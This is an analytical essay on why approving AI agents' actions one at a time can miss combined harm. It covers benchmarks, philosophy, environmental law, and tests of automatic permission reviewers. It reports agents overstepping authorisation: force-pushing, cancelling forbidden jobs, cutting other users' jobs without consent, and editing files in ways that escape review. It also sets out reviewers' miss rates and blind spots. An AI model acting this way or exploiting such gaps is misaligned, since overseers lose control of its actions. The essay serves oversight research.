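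| Model | Runs with any harm | Runs with harm from actions that each looked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| Average of all 13 models | 73.7% | 21.0% |

These figures suggest a limit to what approving single actions could achieve. Across all runs, 73.8 per cent involved harm and 21.3 per cent involved compositional harm. Even a tireless approver who recognised every individually dangerous command might therefore have found nothing to refuse in up to 29 per cent of the harmful runs (21.3 ÷ 73.8).

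The rate of compositional harm varied widely by type of task. It was 32.9 per cent in tasks that tested unauthorised access and 30.8 per cent in those that tested outgoing network connections, but only 8.1 per cent in those that tested the destruction of files. This is what we would expect if the harm comes from combining actions, because an agent must both obtain data and send it to cause a leak, while a single command can delete a folder. Compositional harm also occurred without malicious instructions, at a rate of 15.0 per cent in tasks that had no attacker but offered a risky shortcut.

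A more capable agent doesn't necessarily cause less harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm at twice the rate of its predecessor V3, although it failed or needlessly refused about half as often. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent that is better at carrying out tasks has more opportunities to cause harm. But the two proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had the lowest rates, so ability alone can't explain the harm.

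Every task in the benchmark contained a hazard, so the average of 21.0 per cent does not estimate how often ordinary work ends this way. Human auditors agreed with 350 of the 360 outcome labels they checked, but those labels recorded whether a run was harmful and how it ended, not whether a combination of steps caused the harm. No human approved the actions, so "looked harmless" means that a language model or a rule judged them harmless. The nearest evidence about people comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found that volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the agent's earlier actions and what the request would lead to.

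### Do approved steps lead to an approved result?

In his proposal for approval-directed agents, Paul Christiano argued that if the overseer, Hugh, is coherent, then individual steps that Hugh rates highly will lead to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of. Christiano compared this with maximising some quantity X, where steps that each maximise X produce behaviour that maximises X. He was discussing the steps in an AI's reasoning, but if the argument is sound, it should also apply to the AI's actions.

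The claim holds if Hugh ranks complete outcomes consistently and rates each step by the outcome it will lead to. An agent that always takes the highest-rated step will then reach the best outcome available. Similarly, a driver who knows at every junction how long the rest of the journey would take along each road will get home by the quickest route if she always picks the road with the shortest remaining time. But if she compares only the speed limits of the roads in front of her, she may end up a long way from home, even if she compares them perfectly.

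An approval gate is also a weaker requirement than Christiano's, because it lets through any action that is good enough, not only the highest-rated one. The clinic's manager might reasonably allow any action that costs at most $5 more than the best alternative, because smaller differences aren't worth arguing about. After 4,000 actions, the clinic could have spent $20,000 more than it would have on the best alternatives.

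People with coherent preferences can also lack relevant facts. The receptionist and the bookkeeper could both have perfectly coherent preferences and still each approve one half of a leak.

The condition may be hard to meet. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that can cause him pain. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out the settings, and then he either stays where he is or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

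His preferences are therefore circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. If asked to approve each increase, he could sincerely approve all thousand and regret the result. Quinn thought that most people are like the self-torturer in some way, according to Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013).

Some philosophers reply that he is wrong about the individual steps. If every setting felt the same as the next, then 0 would feel the same as 1,000, which it doesn't. So some steps must make him worse off, even though he can't notice the difference between neighbouring settings. Suppose the pain at setting s is as bad for him as losing 20 × s² dollars.

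| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million better off |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | No better or worse off |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million worse off |

Going from 250 to 251 adds $10,020 worth of pain and pays only $10,000, so he should stop at 250. If he counts any added pain he can't feel as zero, he never stops. On this view, his real preferences are coherent, but he has misjudged them by ignoring differences too small to notice.

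Quinn's own answer was that reason sometimes requires people to stick to a plan. The self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and stop when he gets there, even though one more step will look attractive. He should still follow the plan as long as he foresaw the situation correctly. A critic can object that he would have to reject an option he then prefers, which seems irrational if the purpose of reasoning is to satisfy his preferences.

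Others accept that his preferences are circular but deny that he should always act on them. In their view, he can also judge each setting on its own as good, tolerable or terrible, and he shouldn't end up in a worse category than he needs to. A minority think that someone whose preferences really are circular should go all the way to 1,000, since he would prefer to move on from every earlier setting.

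All of these replies except the minority view require the self-torturer to look beyond the difference between one setting and the next. He needs to know the total harm, or have a plan or a standard for the final result, and an ordinary approval request contains none of these. Christiano's claim can be correct about a coherent overseer and still give the clinic little protection, because a request that shows only the next step encourages the manager to judge as the self-torturer does. The screen shows her the discount for each additional advance payment to Harlow, but the payment increases the clinic's risk by an amount she would hardly notice.

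### When many people each decide a little

A group can get a result that none of its members wanted even when each member's preferences are consistent. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was a passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in any weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped using it.

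Suppose 2,000 people would each have paid $30 a year to have a train available in bad weather, and the line was losing $40,000 a year. Together they valued the train at $60,000 a year, so it was worth keeping. But someone who takes the bus on a dry Tuesday in June pays nothing towards having a train in January. Each traveller decided how to make one journey, and nobody asked them whether the town should have a railway. Kahn's general point was that a hundred consumers who each choose x would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. The travellers' dismay doesn't prove that they would have paid enough to keep the line, though, and the closure may have been right.

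The clinic's old supplier is in the same position as the railway. The manager, her deputy and a nurse may each approve orders from Harlow because Harlow is a few dollars cheaper. If the old supplier then closes the clinic's account, the clinic loses the only firm that delivers in snow, which each of the three might have voted to keep as a backup. Christiano's condition concerns one coherent overseer, and three people who are each coherent may not make coherent decisions as a group.

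### Separate agents sharing a resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested what happens when each person has their own agent in *Worse Together* (2026). They built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, and ran them with up to five models. In some runs, a single agent, called the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

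One set of scenarios takes place at a clinic with a full calendar. Urgent patients call during the morning, and each has to be seen by a deadline. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient to a new time. The researchers counted a success only if both patients got an appointment. There were 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent all came in one call. In the other half, they were spread over two to five calls, for instance from different family members.

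| Model | Scattered facts, one coordinator | Scattered facts, separate agents | Facts in one call, one coordinator | Facts in one call, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

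For three of the models, separate agents did almost as well as the coordinator when the facts arrived together and much worse when they were scattered, which is roughly what happens when no agent sees the whole case. But missing information wasn't the only problem. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked such patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. That looks considerate as a single action, but it made an urgent patient miss the deadline.

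Being able to send messages didn't reliably help either. In other scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or a group trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Somebody told the agent that placed the order about the request 94 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but the message reached that agent's working context before it placed the order only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Agents honoured the request much less often when they hadn't yet seen it.

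Larger teams had a different problem, inaction. In scenarios where researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

The study shows that dividing work among agents can make the overall result worse even when one agent could have handled all of it. This loss is avoidable, since clearer instructions raised both Claude models' results at the clinic above those of their coordinators. The study doesn't measure how often harmless approvals combine into harm, because it has no human approvers and some of the problems were actions that were objectionable on their own. GPT and Qwen agents, for example, often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without those users'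 consent.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems take over this work, people lose both their wages and the influence that came with being needed.

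Individually approved actions can add up to harm without any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers at each company have good reason to delegate a little more to AI. Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further delegation easier. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through decisions that people made for sensible reasons.

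The argument applies to approval gates because competition could gradually weaken them. If the clinic across the street lets its agent order supplies without asking, it saves an hour of its manager's time every day. The first clinic might then stop requiring approval for small orders, and later for larger ones, without anyone at either clinic having to decide that people should no longer control what it buys.

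In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that even if people earn no wages, some will own capital, and AI systems that serve their owners faithfully can invest it for them. He accepts that most people might lose influence, but he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose it too, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a small group holding power. He also thinks handing decisions to an AI that shares people's goals could be an improvement.

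Defenders of the argument reply that owning something or holding an office doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. Aghion and Tirole described this difference between formal and real authority in companies. The monarchy is an imperfect example of gradual loss, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

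Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. But Jedlička is right that they give little attention to open conflict. Their argument is also a chain of plausible mechanisms whose strength nobody has measured. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social upheaval.

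Davidson's most practical objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it has begun, and may have capable AI to help them. This answers the worry about accumulating harm well, since the clinic's owner can stop buying gloves as soon as she sees the total, but it works less well when each step removes a way to undo the earlier ones. If the clinic deletes its old backups before it notices its dependence on Harlow, understanding the problem won't restore them.

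## How can an approver judge the whole and not only the parts?

The clinic's manager approved both steps that gave Harlow Medical the patient list, because she saw only one of them in each request. An agent could instead show her every step of a task and ask her to approve the plan before it takes any of them.

### Approving a plan

A plan helps her judge the whole only if it describes the result as well as the steps. For the move to Harlow's stock software, the agent should list all four stages, their total cost, the data Harlow will hold at the end, and any irreversible steps. The manager would then know that the plan includes deleting the old backups before she agreed to copy the first record, when she could still refuse with almost no loss.

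Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that people may also examine plans more closely than single requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, when it is still easy to change, and they can compare its purpose with their own.

But closer attention doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some neither. All of them had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

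Depending on the task and the group, 75 to 97 per cent of participants were right about the correct plans, but only 3 to 27 per cent were right about the flawed ones. Those who couldn't edit the plans were right roughly half the time, as they would have been if they had trusted all six plans.

| Flawed plan (participants who couldn't edit it) | Distrusted the plan | Assistant got the right result |
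|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 11–21% | 72–78% |
| Book a television repair | 3–10% | 42–44% |

The last column shows that some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan was imperfect, but the assistant usually got the right result. The clearest failure is the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The assistant carried out only one of them and the task failed every time, but at least 80 per cent of these participants trusted the plan.

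Letting people edit the plans didn't make them better judges. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task to between 10 and 13 per cent, but people also spoiled correct plans, and success on an alarm-setting task fell from about 92 per cent to about 79 per cent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones write better plans, though the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

An agent can also depart from a good plan. In the study's travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, the task succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the assistant worked alone and 23 per cent when people checked each action.

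Software can enforce a plan by comparing each action with it and stopping any that doesn't fit. How well this works depends on how detailed the plan is. "Buy gloves from a suitable supplier" would cover almost any payment, while "pay Harlow $640 on Tuesday" would stop the agent if the price rose by $2. A workable plan fixes whatever the manager's decision depended on and gives a range for the rest, such as "pay Harlow up to $700, after delivery". If the agent needs to change the plan, it should show her the whole revised version. Otherwise, a series of small amendments could lead to a plan she would have refused.

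Approving plans works best when the harmful steps belong to the same task. It would not have prevented the leak of the patient list, because the two steps belonged to separate tasks and would have appeared in separate plans. The approver would also have seen the forty glove orders as forty separate plans, each sensible on its own.

### Spending limits and other budgets

Somebody has to add up the glove orders to catch them. Suppose the clinic's owner, who already reviews any single order above $1,000, also sets a limit of $5,000 a week. Five orders at $900 come to $4,500 and go through. The sixth would bring the total to $5,400, so the software holds it for her review, although it is identical to the other five.

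The period matters as much as the amount. Forty orders spread evenly over a year would never reach the weekly limit, but a second limit of $20,000 a year would stop the 23rd. The weekly limit should apply to any seven consecutive days. If the count restarted every Monday, the agent could spend $4,500 on Sunday and another $4,500 the next day. The limit also has to cover all the clinic's agents together, or three agents could spend $15,000 a week.

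When the software stops the sixth order, it should show the owner all six. If it shows her only the last one, she will see a reasonable order for $900 and probably allow it.

The most exact version of such a budget comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people. Suppose a researcher asks how many of the clinic's patients have diabetes. The software adds a random number to the true count, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular patient's record is in the database. The privacy loss is at most ε (epsilon) if

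Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S]

for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers. With ε at 0.1, no answer is more than about 1.1 times as likely with a patient's record as without it.

These losses add up, so fifty answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 5, and the bound on the ratio grows to e⁵, or about 148. The last column below assumes that the researcher is initially 50 per cent confident that a particular patient's record is in the database.

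| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Bound on the probability ratio | Highest confidence the researcher can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

The clinic could set a budget of 1 and stop answering after ten questions. The sum remains a valid upper limit even if the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. An agent also chooses each action based on what happened before.

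A budget like this needs a harm that software can measure. Each answer uses a known amount of the budget, and a theorem gives the rule for adding the amounts. Financial losses are just as easy to add, but most other harms aren't. Copying the patient list to the clinic's own folder exposed nobody, and sharing a folder to give Harlow a calendar would normally expose nobody either. A budget that counted only the harm each step does alone would have recorded a total of zero while Harlow received every patient's address. The clinic could instead count every record the agent copies, but routine backups would then use up the budget.

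A spending limit also doesn't measure the loss of options. Moving to Harlow's software saved the clinic $80 a month, so judged by spending, every stage looked harmless or beneficial.

### Predicting where a run is heading

Catching a harmful combination of actions requires some record of what the agent has already done. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor, SafetyDrift, that keeps a short record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has only read a patient list is at the mild level. If it then sends an email, which it cannot undo, it reaches the violated level.

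The monitor treats these levels as a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each next level depends only on the present one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances from 285 recorded runs. After one step, an agent at the mild level was still there 74 per cent of the time, had moved to elevated 13 per cent of the time, and had committed a violation 13 per cent of the time. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7 per cent. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

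0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24.

Within five steps it is 46 per cent. The monitor uses separate figures for four kinds of task. When the predicted chance passes a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person.

In a test on 72 other runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that contained a violation (94.7 per cent), on average 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8 per cent). The monitor performed far better than the small language model that judged the same runs one action at a time.

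Much of the monitor's success may come from knowing the kind of task. Across all 357 runs in the study, 180 of the 186 violations happened in data-handling and communication tasks. A rule that flagged every such task before the agent started would have caught 97 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms on about 12 per cent of the harmless runs (20 of 171). The monitor did no better on its test runs, so the study doesn't show that following the agent's steps added much.

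Violations were also unusually common in these runs. Suppose the clinic's agents carry out 100 tasks a month and two of them would leak data. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the monitor would probably catch both but also stop about 12 harmless tasks, so only about one warning in seven would be correct.

The short record limits which harms the monitor can detect. It stores the highest level of data and tools, not a total, so the fortieth glove order looks the same as the first. In the published formula, each action also overwrites the entry on reversibility, so the backup deletion would disappear from the record as soon as the agent did something harmless.

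Each record covers a single run, but the two steps that caused the harm at the clinic were a week apart. The clinic could keep one record going permanently, but the entries for data and tools can never decrease. Once the agent had read the patient list and sent one email, any later irreversible action would count as a violation, even an order for gloves. For the same reason, under the model, every agent that runs forever will eventually commit a violation. To be useful over months, a monitor would have to track which data went into which message.

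### Who keeps the running total?

Combined harm can also come from people who don't know about each other's decisions. Environmental law has dealt with this for decades, because hundreds of small permits from different offices can together destroy a wetland. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum called this "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase he borrowed from Alfred Kahn.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American federal agencies must study the effects of major projects before deciding on them, although they may still approve a harmful one. Regulations issued in 1978 required them to consider cumulative impact. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined this as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, regardless of who takes them. The definition covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An official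 considering a small permit therefore had to consider its impact together with that of other actions, even if the permit made little difference by itself.

Agencies also had to avoid "improper segmentation", which means dividing a project into parts to escape a fuller review. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes how a May 2025 Supreme Court decision may have weakened these duties. The case concerned an 85-mile railway in Utah, meant mainly to carry crude oil. The board that approved it had not studied in detail the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Court upheld the approval, ruling that agencies may leave out the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to any reasonable decision about which effects to study.

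The Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, repealed their definition of cumulative impact in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it removed the regulations entirely, arguing that it might have no authority to bind other agencies now that the president had revoked the order behind them.

In February 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) dropped "cumulative" as a category of effects and made it optional to analyse separate projects. It says its bureaus must still consider the same effects, because even the 1978 definition concerned the incremental impact of the proposed action. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* interprets the change as removing the requirement to consider cumulative effects. The department's argument gives little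 weight to the rest of the old definition, which added that impact to everything else. The total can be disastrous even when each increment is too small to matter, as it was for the self-torturer.

There is still a good argument for limiting what an approver must consider. The Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were writing increasingly long studies and taking more and more time to finish them. A review that must consider everything could go on indefinitely, and the clinic's manager would have the same problem if every request came with a year's history of every agent. The permitting rules may change again, because the Senate passed a broad permitting bill on 20 November 2026 and sent it to the House, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*.

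The Department of the Interior did keep one safeguard that would suit an approval gate. It lists routine kinds of action that normally need no detailed study, much like an allowlist. A bureau may approve a larger project because each of its parts is on a list, but only after checking the whole project for unusual risks. The clinic's software could likewise check an agent's whole task for unusual risks, even when every action in it is permitted.

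American banks have long had to add up a customer's cash deposits from the same day and report them if the total exceeds $10,000. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. The first rule is the more useful model for an AI agent because it applies whatever the customer intended. The agent that split an $1,800 payment to Harlow in two was not trying to deceive anyone, so a ban on deliberate evasion might not have covered it. Software that added up the day's payments to Harlow would have stopped the second one.

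All of these rules depend on someone having both the information and the duty to keep the total. The 1978 regulations gave that duty to whoever was deciding on the next action. If keeping the total is optional, an official with a one-year deadline for an environmental assessment has little reason to do it. Telling the clinic's receptionist and bookkeeper to consider cumulative effects would not have been enough, because neither could see the other's list. The clinic would need a log, separate from any one agent, of what all its agents send and to whom, and a particular person responsible for reviewing it.

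### Limiting what the agent can bring about

A clinic could also set limits on the overall situation instead of judging every action. Manheim (2018) proposed a version of this in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, before today's agents existed. He argued that putting a person into every decision would often defeat the purpose of machine learning, because much of the software's value comes from its speed. His paper compares three kinds of limit.

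| Kind of limit | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Provable envelope | A self-driving car stays far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can | No collisions, if all cars obey the rules and the model of their movement is right |
| Circuit breaker | A stock exchange limits how far a price may move | Much less, because the limit isn't based on how the market works |
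| Dynamic envelope | People adjust the limits as conditions change, with help from software that detects the changes | No proof of safety, but people can work at their own speed |

Manheim's example of a dynamic envelope is a system that bans propaganda accounts automatically. An attacker could send it misleading messages until it learned to ban innocent users. Software that detected a sudden change in the messages could pause the system until someone reviewed it, and people could also decide which kinds of account the system may never suspend on its own. A regulator, rather than the people who run the system, could set these limits. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stop-gap.

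Specifications for coding agents now commonly define when a run ends. Of the fifty that Macedo read, 74 per cent named conditions such as success, being blocked or running out of budget. Only one relied mainly on a person to check the work. But a budget limit mostly restricts how long an agent keeps trying, and someone still has to choose limits that relate to harm.

The clinic could require its agents to keep accounts open with at least two suppliers, to have no more than $2,000 in advance payments outstanding with any firm, and to keep backups for a year. These limits apply to the clinic's overall state, so they hold regardless of which agent acts, who approved the action or how many steps it takes to reach the limit. They address the loss of options better than a budget or a monitor does. The backup rule would have stopped the last stage of the move to Harlow's software, however sensible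 that stage looked.

But somebody has to think of each limit, so a list of limits will have gaps for the same reasons a blocklist does. An agent can also bring the clinic right up to every limit at once, with two suppliers, each owing it $2,000, and no money left for the week. Each of these is acceptable alone, but together they might leave the clinic unable to cope with a late delivery.

The limits can drift too. Suppose the owner reviews the $5,000 weekly limit every three months and raises it by 10 per cent each time, because the agent keeps reaching it and nothing has gone wrong. After two years the limit is about $10,700. With only eight decisions to make in that time, she can think about each one, but she still needs to compare the new figure with the original $5,000 as well as with last quarter's.

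## Which decisions should go to a person, and which to an automatic reviewer?

The clinic's owner can carefully review eight changes to a spending limit, but its agents do too much for anyone there to review it all with the same care. AI companies now use automatic reviewers for much of this work. Claude Code already uses one by default, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would soon do the same for individual and team subscribers.

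### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts an agent's actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that change nothing, or that a narrow user rule allows | Reading a file | Runs |
| Changes to files inside the project folder | Editing a program | Runs, because the user can inspect and undo the change later |
| Everything else | Running a command, contacting a website | Goes to the reviewer |

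The reviewer starts with a fast check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the fast check allows the action, it runs. If not, the same model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions let through (52 real cases) | Data leaks let through (1,000 invented cases) |
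|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast check alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, which came from Anthropic employees. The slower check cleared about 810 of those 850, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, so the miss rate rose. The 17 per cent miss rate amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases include only dangerous actions that somebody noticed.

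The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also tried showing it only the commands, which let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The reviewer therefore relies mainly on the user's messages to determine what the user authorised. These messages are less useful when one agent gives work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so the reviewer checks the assignment before the second agent starts.

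When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. False alarms alone would produce twenty refusals in about 5,000 harmless actions. But the limits count only refusals, so a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly allows doesn't bring in a person.

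Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo kept others back for a second test. The reviewer's miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use, where dangerous actions are usually less malicious.

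### Permission that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, after a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. The user hadn't mentioned anything so drastic. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

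The clinic's manager could easily cause the same mistake by telling the agent to "sort out the glove problem". That probably covers ordering from the second supplier, but it may not cover closing the account with the first, even though that would also be a way to sort out the problem. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions to prevent this mistake, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

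The manager has an advantage over any reviewer here because she knows what she meant, but she loses it if she approves the request without reading it.

### Do sessions with the reviewer cause less harm?

Among the sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than in auto mode (2.4 per cent). But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

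The whole difference could also come from how sessions were flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the reviewer had prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so the comparison is weak evidence for the reviewer, even though the gap appeared at every level of severity the company tested.

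### Why another test found 81 per cent misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. They made many of the requests vague and gave forbidden targets names similar to those of permitted targets. For example, in response to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", the agent was allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

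The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the benchmark allowed, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81 per cent). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks.

The reviewer missed some forbidden actions because it never saw them. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without review. Excluding these edits, the reviewer missed 64 of 91 forbidden actions, or 70 per cent. According to *Shall We Approve?*, edits inside the working folder still skipped the reviewer in a later version of Claude Code.

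The remaining gap has more to do with what the test counted as forbidden. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The reviewers missed 54 per cent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but deleting any except the user's own counted as forbidden.

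The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers didn't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

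The 81 per cent therefore mostly reflects how badly a reviewer does when it has to guess an unstated rule. Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from actions that somebody had already recognised as excessive, which were probably clearer cases. The clinic couldn't use either figure to predict how well its reviewer would do, because that depends on how precisely its manager writes her instructions.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the reviewer's model in Codex with a more capable one, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. More information helped only after the rules were clear. For example, telling a reviewer that a job belongs to Bob doesn't help protect the job unless the reviewer has also been told that Bob's jobs are off limits.

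Once the rules were clear, reviewers' accuracy depended heavily on seeing tool outputs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while an earlier output shows who owns it. When Yang and colleagues tested several models with the rules stated, the miss rate for cancelled jobs was 60 per cent without tool outputs and 4 per cent with them. This is a serious drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool outputs from its reviewer. However, Anthropic wanted to keep an attacker's instructions away from the reviewer, and the tests didn't include outputs containing such instructions.

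When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated in the request, none proposed a forbidden action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent. A manager who states a rule at the start may therefore prevent more harm than one who reviews the agent's actions afterwards. However, the researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, and a real manager would forget some.

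### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI first limits what its agent can do without review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits its access to files and the internet, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

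- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720.
- It refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 refusals and asked the user after 3.

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of 3. Most of this reduction came from the sandbox, which made review unnecessary for 93 per cent of the actions. In a separate test, the automatic reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic actions in which an agent went too far in trying to help.

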